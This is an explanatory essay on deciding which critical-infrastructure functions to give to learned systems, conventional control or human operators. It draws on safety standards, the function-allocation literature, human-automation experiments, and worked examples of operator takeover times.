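# Deciding which functions in critical infrastructure to give to learned systems

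## The functions of a grid or plant and the three ways to perform them

Critical infrastructure means the installations that a society cannot do without for long, such as power grids, waterworks, refineries and chemical plants. Running one involves many tasks at once, such as estimating tomorrow's demand, holding a temperature steady, disconnecting a faulty cable and shutting a valve before a vessel bursts. A function is one such task, stated without saying who or what performs it. For example, "keep this part of the column at 95 °C" is a function, and a temperature controller is one possible performer of it.

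Each function in a grid or plant can be performed by conventional control, a learned system, an operator, or a combination of these. Conventional control follows rules or equations that engineers wrote down. A learned system is software whose behaviour comes from training on data. An operator is a person, usually in a control room. Function allocation means deciding which of them performs each function. Machines have run the fast parts of grids and plants for most of a century. The newer question is whether learned systems should take over from equipment whose rules an engineer can read.

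Four examples show the range of functions in a grid or plant: (a) forecasting the next day's electricity demand for a grid, (b) controlling the temperature of a distillation column, (c) choosing switching actions to relieve an overloaded transmission line, and (d) shutting a plant down in an emergency when the pressure rises too high.

### Time limits, from milliseconds to days

A short circuit on a transmission line can wreck equipment and destabilise nearby generators. Protection systems have to detect it within milliseconds and open the circuit breakers in roughly a tenth of a second, which is too fast for a person to take part.

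Frequency control is slower. Supply and demand on a grid must match from moment to moment, and when a power station drops out, the frequency of the alternating current begins to fall. The *Frequency Response Standard Background Document* (2012) from NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, separates primary, secondary and tertiary control. Primary control comes from devices that act on local measurements, chiefly the governors that regulate generator speed. Secondary control comes from a central control system and returns the frequency to its scheduled value. Tertiary control works through dispatch, which divides production among power stations. EEPower's *Frequency Control in a Power System* gives response times of 15 to 30 seconds for primary control, 200 seconds for secondary and 15 minutes for tertiary, though system operators set their own values. Primary control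 lasts only about 15 minutes, so secondary control has to free up the primary reserve before then, and tertiary control in turn frees up the secondary reserve.

Many power stations take hours to start, so grid operators decide a day ahead which units they will be able to call on. EPFL describes this step, known as unit commitment, in an encyclopedia entry on grid balancing. Function (a) provides input to this step. Decisions about new lines and power stations have longer horizons, which the University of Texas at San Antonio (UTSA) puts at years to decades.

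Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare describe these functions as a temporal hierarchy, in which each function optimises its own decisions within constraints set by the slower ones. For example, if yesterday's forecast was too low and too few units are warm this morning, a dispatcher cannot get power from the cold ones in the next 15 minutes.

The functions of a process plant similarly run on different timescales. An overpressure shutdown acts within seconds, feedback loops adjust valves every second or so, supervisory software changes the loops' targets over minutes or hours, and people schedule production by the day or week.

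### The Purdue levels

Engineers also sort control equipment by its place in the plant's network, usually with the Purdue model. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cyber-security agencies, use this model in their joint guidance on AI in operational technology (the computers and networks that control physical equipment).

| Level | What it contains | Typical work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Field devices: sensors, valves, motors | Measuring a pressure, moving a valve |
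| 1 | Local controllers, such as programmable logic controllers | Running a feedback loop |
| 2 | Supervision of one process or line, including operators' screens | Raising alarms, changing targets |
| 3 | Supervision of a whole site, including databases of past measurements | Planning maintenance, coordinating production |
| 4 and 5 | Enterprise and business networks | Orders, business planning, company-wide analysis |

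Function (b) runs at Level 1, with targets set from Level 2. Function (d) also runs at Level 1, usually on separate hardware. The grid functions fit the levels less well, because the model was developed around factories and a grid control centre supervises equipment spread over thousands of kilometres. Function (c) belongs roughly at Levels 2 and 3, and (a) roughly at Levels 3 and 4. According to the two agencies, predictive models are typical of Levels 0 to 3 and language models of Levels 4 and 5.

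A level is a position in a network and does not measure potential harm. Level 1, for example, may include both the controller that ventilates a storeroom and the one that shuts down a reactor.

### How each performer produces an action

The simplest conventional device is the relay. An engineer can fully describe the behaviour of an overcurrent relay in one sentence: it sends a trip signal to the breaker when the current in a line stays above a threshold for a set time.

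A feedback loop acts continuously. The controller subtracts the measured temperature from the target, or set-point, to get an error e, and computes a valve position from it:

u = Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt + Kd·de/dt

The first term responds to the present error, the second to accumulated error, and the third to how fast the error is changing. Engineers tune the three constants for each process.

In model predictive control, engineers supply equations for how the plant will respond to each possible move. At every step, the controller searches for the sequence of moves that minimises a score, such as the sum of squared temperature errors over the next hour plus a penalty for large valve movements, while keeping valves and pressures within stated limits. It carries out only the first move, then takes fresh measurements and solves the problem again.

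One kind of learned system, the supervised predictor, learns from examples with known answers. To build one that forecasts demand, developers give it the weather, calendar and demand data for past days, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters until its predictions come close to the actual demand. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from ERCOT, which manages 90% of the Texas electric load, treats demand forecasting as one of the operator's core responsibilities and an obvious place for such models. The predictor outputs a number, and a person or another system acts on it.

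A reinforcement-learning policy outputs the action itself. During training, usually in a simulator, the software tries actions, receives rewards or penalties, and shifts towards the choices that bring the highest total reward over time. For function (c), the reward might fall with every line loaded above its rating and every customer cut off. The trained policy maps the state of the grid to a switching action.

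A language-model agent works by reading and writing text. Its model has learned from large amounts of writing to produce a plausible continuation of whatever it receives. Developers surround the model with software that feeds it alarms, measurements and procedures, carries out the commands it writes (such as a request to run a grid simulation), and returns the results as text. Developers usually build some randomness into the output, as CISA and ASD's ACSC point out, so the agent may respond differently to the same alarm on different days.

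In all these cases the designer supplies data and a goal, and training produces the rule that connects input to output. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2023), a draft technical report on AI and functional safety, treats this as the main difference from ordinary engineering, since the data define the behaviour more than a specification does.

The line between learned systems and conventional control is a little blurred. Engineers often fit the coefficients of a predictive controller to plant tests, and ERCOT lists plain linear regression under supervised learning, whereas CISA and ASD's ACSC separate traditional statistical modelling from machine learning. The two agencies define "AI" broadly enough to include ladder logic, the relay-style programs of ordinary industrial controllers, so the term doesn't help to draw the line. A more useful test is whether an engineer chose the form of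 the rule and can tell from it what it will do for any input.

Operators read screens and alarms, compare them with procedures and a mental picture of the plant, and act by changing a set-point, pressing a button or telephoning someone in the field. They can use information that no sensor records, such as a smell or a report from a maintenance crew. They need at least seconds to respond, and often minutes.

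### Advisory and closed-loop use

The same learned system can have very different amounts of control, depending on how its output is used. In advisory use, it recommends actions, and a person or a conventional system acts. In closed-loop use, its output acts on the equipment without a person approving each action. A switching policy that lists three options for a dispatcher is advisory, but the same model becomes closed-loop if its output is connected to the breakers.

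Some cases are harder to classify. A learned system's demand forecast is still advice if a conventional scheduling program uses it, along with fuel prices and reserve requirements, to decide the schedule. If a learned system chooses a set-point and a conventional feedback loop follows it automatically, that is closed-loop use, because the loop only carries out the learned system's choice.

### The control layer and the safety layer

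Most hazardous plants have two control systems. The basic process control system runs the plant from day to day. The safety instrumented system monitors for specific hazards and rarely acts, but when a measurement crosses a limit, it forces the plant into a safe state. It consists of sensors, a logic solver that determines whether to act, and final elements such as valves. These terms come from IEC 61511, the process industry's standard. India adopted the 2003 edition unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2009), and a second international edition followed in 2016.

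The preferred arrangement is to separate the safety system from the equipment and its ordinary controls (Carrone, 2016, *Controls and Machine Protection Systems*). Suppose the safety system and the basic controller read the same pressure sensor, and the sensor sticks at a low value. The controller adds heat to correct a fall in pressure that never happened, and the safety system cannot detect the resulting rise, so a single fault both causes the emergency and disables the protection against it. The 2003 standard forbids such sharing unless an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable.

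The standard also limits how much a plant may rely on its basic control system. Unless that system itself meets the safety standard, engineers must assume an average of at least one dangerous failure every 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. If they count the system as a layer of protection, they may credit it only with cutting the risk by a factor of less than ten.

A safety function is a function that brings equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, in the face of a specific hazard. An occasion on which it has to act is a demand. The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that it does not work on such an occasion, and its inverse is the risk reduction factor: a PFD of 0.01 means that 99 demands in 100 end safely. A safety integrity level (SIL) is one of four grades of required reliability. Intertek (2026) gives the bands from IEC 61508, the general standard behind IEC 61511:

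| SIL | Demand mode: average PFD | Continuous mode: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The demand column is for functions that have to act no more than once a year. The other column is for functions that have to act more often, and for those in continuous use, whose failure immediately creates the hazard even if nothing else goes wrong. The two scales roughly agree at one demand a year, where a PFD of 0.1 gives 0.1 failures a year and 10⁻⁵ failures per hour gives about 0.09.

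The PFD depends on maintenance as well as design. *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (Jahanian, 2025) gives the approximation PFD = λτ/2 for a single component, where λ is the rate of dangerous failures that stay hidden and τ is the time between tests that would reveal them. The formula divides by two because a valve that sticks at a random moment between two tests stays stuck, on average, for half the interval. A shutdown valve with one hidden failure per million hours has a PFD of about 0.0044 if it is tested every year (8,760 hours), which is in the SIL 2 band. If it is tested every three years, its PFD rises to about 0.013, which is in the SIL 1 band.

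If the pressure in a vessel rises dangerously once in ten years and this valve, tested yearly, is the only defence, the vessel will overpressure about 0.1 × 0.0044 = 0.00044 times a year, or once in about 2,300 years. Jahanian stresses that this multiplication is valid only if the layers are independent of each other and of whatever caused the problem. A shared sensor would violate that independence.

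### The four example functions

| Function | Time available | Effect of a wrong action | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Next-day demand forecast | Hours | Too many or too few power stations ready | Mostly, at a cost, until the reserves run out |
| (b) Column temperature control | Seconds per adjustment; minutes to hours for the column to respond | Impure product, wasted energy, at worst rising pressure | Usually, within hours |
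| (c) Relieving an overloaded line | Minutes | Overload moves to other lines and may spread | The switching, yes; a blackout, only over hours or days |
| (d) Shutdown on overpressure | Seconds | No action: rupture. Needless action: lost production | A rupture, no; a needless shutdown, yes |

Forecasters have a whole day to catch an error in (a). They revise their figures as the weather becomes clearer, and the grid holds reserves to cover any error that remains. But if a forecast is far too low on an extreme day, the operator may have to cut customers off.

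A distillation column separates a liquid mixture by boiling point. Heat enters at the bottom, vapour rises and condenses at the top, and the temperature partway up indicates how pure the products are. The controller for (b) adjusts the heat, or the flow of condensed liquid back into the column. A poor adjustment spoils some product, which the plant can often distil again. If a failure of (b) keeps overheating the column, the pressure rises and (d) has to act.

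In (c), a line that carries too much current heats up and sags, and it may touch a tree or trip on its own protection. Opening or closing breakers elsewhere changes the paths the power takes. The dispatcher, or the software, has perhaps 5 to 30 minutes to act, depending on how far the line exceeds its rating. Breakers can be combined in an enormous number of ways, and a bad choice can push a second line over its limit. Reclosing a breaker takes moments, but by then other lines may have tripped.

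Of the four, only (d) is a safety function under IEC 61511, and only it would ordinarily carry a SIL. Its logic can be as simple as a relay's: if the pressure exceeds the limit, close the feed valve and cut the heat. The standard requires the plant to then stay in its safe state until someone resets the system, unless the designers have specified otherwise. It also requires the designers to state how many false trips they will tolerate.

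## Dividing work between operators and machines

A protection relay has to act faster than a person can, so its work must be automated. The choice is less clear for function (c), relieving an overloaded line. The 5 to 30 minutes available are often long enough for a dispatcher, and software can also do the job. Since 1951, psychologists and engineers have proposed methods for deciding such cases, mostly for aircraft and nuclear plants. They had conventional automation in mind, so each method also needs to be assessed for how well it applies to learned systems.

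### Fitts's list and Jordan's objection

In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts and nine co-authors published a report on air traffic control that compared people with the machines of the day. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reprint the comparison, which has six entries for people and five for machines:

| People seemed better at | Machines seemed better at |
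|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Reasoning deductively, including computation |
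| Reasoning inductively | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Read literally, the list means that designers should automate whatever machines do better and leave the rest to people. Function (c) includes work suited to each. Working out the power flows for each possible combination of breakers is computation, which favours the machine. Deciding whether to believe a suspicious meter reading, or remembering that a crew is working near one of the lines, takes judgement and memory, which favours the dispatcher. The list gives no weights to these considerations, so designers cannot use it to decide whether the machine or the dispatcher should perform the function.

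Some entries in Fitts's list of what people and machines each do better no longer hold. The list assigned inductive reasoning to people, but learned systems also reason inductively, since training derives a general rule from examples. Fitts's group had warned that nobody could foresee what machines might one day do. Fitts later called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading". Even so, a 1997 survey of practitioners' methods, cited by de Winter and Dodou, found that the list and its variants were still the most widely used technique.

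In 1963 Nehemiah Jordan accepted the facts in the list but objected to comparing people with machines. To compare a dispatcher with a machine, an analyst has to describe the dispatcher's work in machine terms, such as speed, accuracy and memory. But once a task has been described that precisely, an engineer can usually build a machine that does it better. The comparison therefore tends to favor replacing the person, whatever the analyst intended. Jordan thought people and machines were complementary, because people are flexible but inconsistent while machines are consistent but inflexible. For (c), this suggests having software test thousands of switching actions against a model of the grid, and having the dispatcher reject those that are impossible for reasons the model does not contain. This arrangement does not settle whether the dispatcher or the software gives the final command to the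 breaker.

James Reason wrote in 1987 that a machine should do any task that can be described exactly, and that only a flexible human being can do the rest. The second half of that rule no longer holds for learned systems, because engineers can train a policy to pick good switching actions without writing down how an experienced dispatcher picks them. Engineers therefore no longer have to leave a task to people just because they can't specify it.

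### The nuclear procedure

Nuclear regulators needed a method whose results they could check. A 1983 American report, NUREG/CR-3331, turned Fitts's comparison into a chart with human performance on one axis and machine performance on the other. *Demonstration and Evaluation of the Human-Technology Integration Function Allocation Methodology* (Kovesdi, Hunton and colleagues, 2022) reproduces the chart. A function must go to people if they do it well and automation does it badly, and to automation if the reverse is true. If both do it well, it goes to whichever is slightly better, and in a band in the middle of the chart the designer is free to choose. If both do it badly, neither assignment is acceptable, a case that Fitts's list does not cover. Analysts first check whether a law or a technical limit already determines the assignment. If not, they break the function into sensing, thinking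 and moving, and use expert judgement and published data on human performance to estimate how well a person and a machine would do each part.

The current American procedure is in NUREG-0711 (2012), the guide that staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission use to review the human-factors work behind a plant design.

1. List the functions the plant must perform to meet its goals, and break each one down until it reaches a piece of equipment, some software or a human action.
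2. For each high-level function, state its purpose, the conditions under which the plant needs it, and the measurements that show it is available, running, succeeding and ready to stop.
3. Choose one of five levels: manual control, shared operation, operation by consent (the automation acts once a person tells it to), operation by exception (it acts unless predefined circumstances call for a person), or fully automatic.
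4. Write down the reasons for the choice, such as response time, operating experience, regulation or cost.
5. Add up everything assigned to people, including the duty to monitor the automation, detect its failures and take over, and check that the pieces do not interfere with each other.
6. Repeat the analysis as the design changes, and keep it up to date until the plant closes.

The fifth step goes well beyond Fitts's list, which, read literally, relieves the operator of any function given to a machine. Under NUREG-0711, the operator must still monitor that function, and the designer must show that the operator has the capacity to do so.

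IEC 61839, the international standard for nuclear control rooms, sorts functions into four groups. According to Kovesdi and colleagues, designers must automate a function if it requires speed, high repeatability or processing large amounts of data, if it takes place somewhere too hostile for people, or if an error would be severe or hard to correct. Long, monotonous tasks are better automated. Tasks that need flexibility or rules of thumb should go to people. The fourth group covers functions that need both people and automation, for example where automation detects a condition and an operator decides how to respond.

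For (c), steps 1 and 2 are straightforward. The purpose is to bring every line below its rating. The function starts when a line exceeds its rating, is available if the breakers and measurements are working, and can stop when all loadings are back within limits. The sorting is harder because the volume of data and the severity of a mistake that spreads favour automation, while the need for flexibility favours people. The likely result is a shared function, with operation by consent.

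One of the standard's criteria is that severe consequences count in favour of mandatory automation. This rests on the assumption that automation is more dependable than a person, which is fair for a relay or a tested logic solver. Without evidence that a learned policy is similarly dependable, severe consequences are instead a reason for caution about using it.

Kovesdi and colleagues also describe practical limits. The procedures are written for designs that start from scratch, but most work is on existing plants, where the vendor's equipment can be configured in only a few ways. Published American examples are scarce, and most guidance covers safety more than production. Their own demonstration was with Constellation Energy, which was replacing a plant's safety-related controls with digital ones. They held a workshop based on operating scenarios, with expert observers, questionnaires on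 workload and awareness, and a discussion after each scenario. A grid operator could hold a similar workshop for (c) before buying anything.

### Four stages, each with its own degree of automation

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, replaced the single choice per function with four. They split a task into acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting, and a designer can automate each stage to a different degree. One possible allocation of (c) looks like this:

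| Stage | Work in function (c) | Possible allocation |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Collect line loadings and breaker positions | Fully automatic |
| Analysing information | Calculate how each switching action would change the flows | Fully automatic |
| Deciding | Choose an action | Software proposes three, dispatcher chooses |
| Acting | Open or close breakers | Software sends the commands once the dispatcher confirms |

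This is advisory use, as described in the previous section. If the software also chooses and no longer waits for confirmation, the use becomes closed-loop, but the first two rows of the table stay the same. A utility can also use a learned system for the second row only, for instance to estimate flows quickly, and leave the choice to an optimiser whose equations engineers wrote.

Many researchers combine the stages with a ten-point scale, proposed by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank in 1978, that runs from fully manual to fully autonomous. Others doubt that such scales help designers. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), point out that a process plant mixes protections, controllers, scripts and programs, so placing the whole plant on one scale is guesswork. They describe airlines that wrote policies around fixed levels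 of automation and later dropped those policies, because pilots combine the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight computer in ways that can't be ranked by level. At a drilling-automation workshop in 2014, a speaker asked whether anyone had found the levels useful, and nobody said yes. This evidence comes more from practice than from tests, but it suggests using the four stages as a checklist and not expecting a scale rating to predict much.

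### Requirements for the whole job

Allocating functions one at a time can still produce a job that nobody can do. Later human-factors work therefore set five requirements for an allocation as a whole. Each person or machine must be able to perform every function it receives, and to perform all of them together under realistic conditions. The coordination that the split requires must be manageable. The split must fit the way the work unfolds over time. Finally, designers should choose the split deliberately, before anyone builds the technology and the screens.

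Function (c) could easily meet the first of these requirements and fail the next two. A dispatcher may handle one overload comfortably, but in a storm three overloads arrive with dozens of alarms and phone calls, and software that requests approval every two minutes adds to the workload. The dispatcher and the software may also be changing the same part of the grid, so each needs information about the other's next action, or their actions may cancel out. The last requirement is a warning against automating whatever the vendor can automate and giving the dispatcher the remaining tasks, which may not form a coherent job.

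A company can give software the authority to open a breaker, but it still holds the dispatcher responsible for the outcome. A dispatcher who cannot judge whether the software is right can only trust or override it blindly, and if something goes wrong, investigators will attribute either choice to human error.

### Allocation that changes during operation

A fixed division of work between operator and machine has to suit both a quiet night and a storm. Adaptive schemes shift work between them as conditions change. In one laboratory example, a person and a robot assembled a device together. An algorithm divided the tasks by how demanding they were, then monitored the person's speed and errors. The robot took on more tasks when the person slowed or made too many mistakes, and returned them when the person's performance recovered.

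*What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us...* (Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), a review of 123 sources by researchers at the US nuclear regulator, describes this experiment. All 111 sources that discussed how to keep people involved favoured adaptive allocation over a fixed split between operator and machine. Most preferred to let the operator decide when to switch. They also overwhelmingly recommended a moderate degree of automation, in which the machine acts after the operator approves, or acts and leaves the operator a limited time to intervene.

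Such agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because about 39% of the sources were purely qualitative and many proposed a framework without testing it in a working control room. The reviewers also left out the results of any search term that returned more than 1,000 hits, to keep the task manageable, though they recovered some of the missing papers from reference lists. Most of the literature also predates language-model agents, so its common assumption that machines cannot exercise judgement may soon stop being true.

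An adaptive version of (c) might leave single overloads to the dispatcher and let the software act alone when several lines are overloaded at once. That protects the dispatcher from too much work at once, but it also gives the learned system full control in the rare, disturbed conditions that its training data are least likely to cover. The opposite rule, which transfers control to the dispatcher in unfamiliar grid states, hands over the hardest cases without warning. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, criticises earlier allocation methods for neglecting uncertainty in the environment, and whether this scheme works depends on the uncertain cases. Changes of control also make the software's behaviour harder to predict, which is one reason to let the dispatcher trigger them.

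### The objection that automation changes the remaining work

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that moving part of a job to a machine rarely leaves the rest as it was, contrary to what a literal reading of Fitts's list assumes. Designers automate the parts they understand, and the operator keeps the parts they could not automate, which are often the hardest. The operator must also watch the automation and take over when it fails. People are poor at watching for events that almost never happen. Taking over requires a current picture of the plant and practised skills, and the automation removes the everyday work that supplied both. Operators get less practice as the automation improves, so the most reliable systems may need the most operator training.

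With (c), suppose software resolves 49 out of 50 overloads. The dispatcher used to handle all 50, most of them simple, and learned from them how the grid responds. Now the dispatcher handles only the one the software could not resolve. That overload is harder than average, and the dispatcher has not switched a line under pressure for months.

Sidney Dekker and David Woods took the argument further in 2002, in passages that de Winter and Dodou quote. They rejected the "false idea that people and computers have fixed strengths and weaknesses", and wanted developers to stop asking who does what and ask instead how to make automation a good team player. Parasuraman and his colleagues had already conceded part of the point in their abstract, where they write that automation changes human activity and can create new demands for coordination.

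Defenders of structured allocation have replied to these criticisms. Gavan Lintern answered that researchers who drop the question of allocation cannot expect engineers to take them seriously. Sheridan added that nobody has yet defined cooperation between person and machine in usable terms. De Winter and Dodou argue that theories of teamwork are hard to disprove and give no explicit guidance on whether to automate a particular function. They also show that the 1951 report raised many of the problems that its critics later used against it. The report advised "great caution" in assuming that people can monitor complex machines and take over when the machines break down, and it predicted that pilots who relied on autopilots would lose some of their manual skill.

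The replies are right that someone at the utility has to decide whether to connect the software's output to the breakers, and that "make it a team player" does not settle the question. But de Winter and Dodou defend the list mainly as a scientific theory that describes which functions people have automated. Describing past choices is different from guiding the next one, where Bainbridge's objection still stands. A reasonable way to combine the two is to allocate functions provisionally, then write out the job that remains for the operator and test whether a person can do it. In NUREG-0711, which points in this direction, the NRC warns that changing one system may affect how well operators perform other functions that seem unrelated.

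### Experiments on people as monitors

If Bainbridge is right, more automation should improve performance while the automation works but make it worse when the automation fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, from the idea that higher trees fall harder. Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues tested it in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. According to *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, each experiment had to vary the degree of automation and measure performance on the automated task. It also had to measure either performance after the automation failed unexpectedly or participants' awareness of the situation beforehand. With more automation, routine performance improved and workload fell, but performance after a failure and situation awareness got worse.

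Few of the participants were professional operators. Jamieson and Skraaning count only four of the 18 experiments as using people other than students, and in one of those the military participants were working outside their expertise. They report the results of these four as rank correlations, where 1 means that the measure rose with every step up in automation and 0 means no detectable relation. For airline pilots in a full simulator, the correlation was 1 for routine performance. For air traffic controllers, it was 0 on all six measures. One military study found correlations of 0 on both of the measures it reported, and the other found −0.82 for routine performance, the opposite of the predicted benefit.

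The ranking counted only statistically significant differences, so a real effect that a small experiment failed to detect would also appear as 0. These zeros therefore do not rule out an effect among professionals, but the four studies give little support for the prediction.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the predicted trade-offs of greater automation on licensed nuclear crews in a full-scope simulator, a replica of the whole control room. The crews followed realistic procedures, either manually or with one of three degrees of computer support. Contrary to the prediction, their awareness increased with automation. The expected changes in workload and in performance after a failure did not appear.

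Wickens and colleagues dispute that this was a fair test. Their main objection, which is a good one, is that a valve in the plant's pressure-relief system failed in the simulator while the computerised procedures kept working, so the crews never had to cope with losing the procedures or getting bad advice from them. Software that helps people find faults should help them find a stuck valve. The awareness measure recorded whether operators knew which readings mattered, not whether they knew what the readings were. Each condition had eight crews, perhaps too few to detect a difference, and the study did not measure routine performance. The crews' own ratings did suggest that they felt more out of the loop as automation increased.

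For function (c), the two sides are talking about different failures. The simulator study is encouraging for cases where the grid is in trouble but the dispatcher's software works. The meta-analysis applies when the software itself has gone wrong, which is the case that matters for a fallback, but the evidence for that case still comes mostly from students.

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments to test whether a person and an AI together do better than either alone. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two partners, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. When people were better than the AI, the combination tended to do better than people alone, but when the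 AI was better, it tended to do worse than the AI alone.

Choosing a switching action is a decision. If a learned policy chose better than dispatchers, the meta-analysis suggests that requiring dispatchers to approve each choice would lower average quality, because they would sometimes reject good actions and accept bad ones. Approval could still be useful, because the experiments measured average performance over many cases, while a utility may want approval mainly to stop one disastrous action in a thousand. The meta-analysis can't show how often a dispatcher would catch that action, yet official advice to keep a human in the loop often relies on people catching such actions.

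Better displays are a common remedy, since an operator who can see what the software is doing should notice sooner when it goes wrong. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found that such displays helped when the automation controlled individual components, such as a single valve or pump. A further experiment did not find the same benefit for automation that carried out procedure steps itself. Software that runs a sequence of switching actions resembles the second kind, so a utility should test its display before relying on it.

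### From the laboratory to the control room

Whether a laboratory result holds in practice depends largely on the kind of task. *Novices as models of expert operators*, from a test facility of the US nuclear regulator, concludes that student novices can stand in for expert operators in identifying safety concerns about workload. The method reduces the scope of the job but keeps the remaining tasks the same. Dickerson and colleagues explain that the simplified simulators focus on tasks that depend on practised skills and written rules, and that novices and operators perform these tasks in much the same way.

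An operator who takes over from failed software has to work out what has happened, often without a procedure that fits, and experience matters more in this kind of task. An expert may spot the problem sooner than a student by recognizing that the numbers look wrong. But the expert may have worked with the software for two years without seeing it fail, while a student in an experiment meets a failure within hours and may partly expect one. Laboratory studies of students could therefore underestimate how well operators diagnose failures and overestimate how vigilant they are, and there is no general correction for either error.

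A control room also has several people, who may catch each other's mistakes or may each assume that someone else is watching. The safest inference from the laboratory is that a failure of heavily automated work can be harder to recover from, so the designer should check for this. Measuring how much harder recovery is in a particular control room requires exercises there, with the real crew and with failures the crew does not expect.

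### A test for whether the operator is a real fallback

A design document may name the operator as the fallback for a learned system. That is credible only if the operator has enough time:

time to notice + time to diagnose + time to act < time before harm

The time available to the operator starts when the system begins to go wrong, which may be well before the first alarm. In NUREG-0711, the NRC's example of an operator failing the test is an action needed within seconds of a pump trip. A designer should probably automate that action, because operators are unlikely to recognise the trip and respond so quickly. Function (d) fails the test for the same reason. Functions (b) and (c) need some arithmetic, for which the figures below are illustrative. A real plant would measure its own.

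**Column temperature (b).** Suppose a learned controller fails and leaves the steam valve too far open. The temperature partway up the column starts at 95 °C and rises by 0.5 °C a minute. The alarm sounds at 97 °C, after 4 minutes, and the product goes out of specification at 98 °C, after 6 minutes. The pressure would take 40 minutes to reach the shutdown limit. The operator needs 1 minute to pick out the alarm, 8 minutes to rule out a bad sensor or a change in the feed, and 1 minute to switch the loop to manual and cut the steam.

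The total is 4 + 1 + 8 + 1 = 14 minutes. The operator is therefore fast enough to prevent an emergency shutdown, with 26 minutes to spare, but too slow to keep the product from spoiling. Lowering the alarm to 96 °C would save only 2 minutes. To protect the product, the plant would need something that responds without waiting for a diagnosis, such as automatic fallback to a conventional loop.

The answer also depends on how the system fails. If the temperature sensor sticks at 95 °C, the alarm never sounds, and the operator may notice only when the pressure rises or a laboratory sample shows a problem. Noticing then takes perhaps an hour instead of 5 minutes, and the operator no longer passes the test for either kind of harm. An operator who relies on the same faulty reading as the controller is not an independent layer of protection. A designer has to run the test for each plausible failure.

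**Relieving an overloaded line (c).** The time before harm depends on how fast the line heats up. The heat from the current is roughly proportional to its square, and the wire approaches its new temperature gradually. If θ is the wire's temperature above the surrounding air, then

θ(t) = θ∞ − (θ∞ − θ₀)·e^(−t/τ)

where θ₀ is the value at the start, θ∞ is the value the wire would eventually reach, and τ is a time constant, here 15 minutes. Take a line that runs 50 °C above the air at its full rating and sags dangerously at 65 °C above. Before the disturbance it carries 90% of its rating, so θ₀ = 50 × 0.9² = 40.5 °C. At 120%, θ∞ = 50 × 1.2² = 72 °C. Solving for the moment when θ reaches 65 °C gives t = 15 × ln(31.5/7), or about 23 minutes. Other loadings give the following times:

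| Loading after the disturbance | Time until dangerous sag |
|---|---|
| 110% | Never reached |
| 120% | 23 minutes |
| 140% | 8 minutes |
| 160% | 5 minutes |

If the switching software is running in closed loop and finds no valid action, the dispatcher needs 1 minute to notice, 4 minutes to determine that the software won't solve the problem, 7 minutes to find and check another switching action, and 2 minutes to carry it out. These steps take 14 minutes in total, so the dispatcher can serve as a fallback at 120% but not at 140% or 160%.

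A wrong action by the software leaves the dispatcher less time than no action. If the software first spends 6 minutes on switching that does not help, the total rises to 20 minutes, which leaves a margin of 3 minutes at 120% load. If the wrong action overloads a second line to 140%, that line has its own time limit, and the dispatcher may have 8 minutes or less to deal with both.

Advisory use shortens the sequence because the dispatcher is already involved. The dispatcher might take 9 minutes to notice the overload, read the options, check one and carry it out. That leaves ample time at 120% load, but at 140% even the approval step is slightly too slow. A grid that expects such overloads needs automatic action, larger line margins, or a switching plan that dispatchers have approved in advance.

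Average times are too optimistic for this test, since roughly half of all takeovers will take longer. A utility should time several crews in a simulator, at inconvenient hours and without telling them which system will fail, and then use a slow result, such as the time within which crews complete 95% of attempts. The NRC suggests a similar margin in NUREG-0711, where an applicant can show that operators finish an action in less time than the analysis allows.

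### Loss of manual skill and the cost of keeping it

The estimate of 7 minutes to find another switching action is for a dispatcher who does this regularly. One who has not done it for a year might take 12. The total time needed after a wrong action by the software would then rise from 20 minutes to 25, which is more than the 23 available. The dispatcher could no longer serve as the fallback, even though the software and the grid had not changed. The result of the takeover test therefore depends partly on the dispatcher's skill, and a result from the first year after installation may not hold in the fifth.

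There is little documentation of how quickly operators lose control-room skills. The 1951 report gave the example of pilots who get worse at manual landings, and a 1998 expert panel on air traffic control expected controllers to lose skill at resolving conflicts if they came to rely on automated advice. De Winter and Dodou note that the panel called for urgent research. Dickerson and colleagues report that skill loss is commonly described as a problem with highly automated systems in the literature they reviewed, but their review doesn't show how skill declines over time in a way that a utility could use to decide how often to train operators.

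Operators can stay practiced at tasks they rarely perform. They can take back an automated task from time to time. Airport baggage screeners in the United States receive training trials mixed in with real bags, so that they keep looking for things they hardly ever see. Control-room crews at the American Missile Defense Agency, who may never operate the real controls outside training, train on an identical system.

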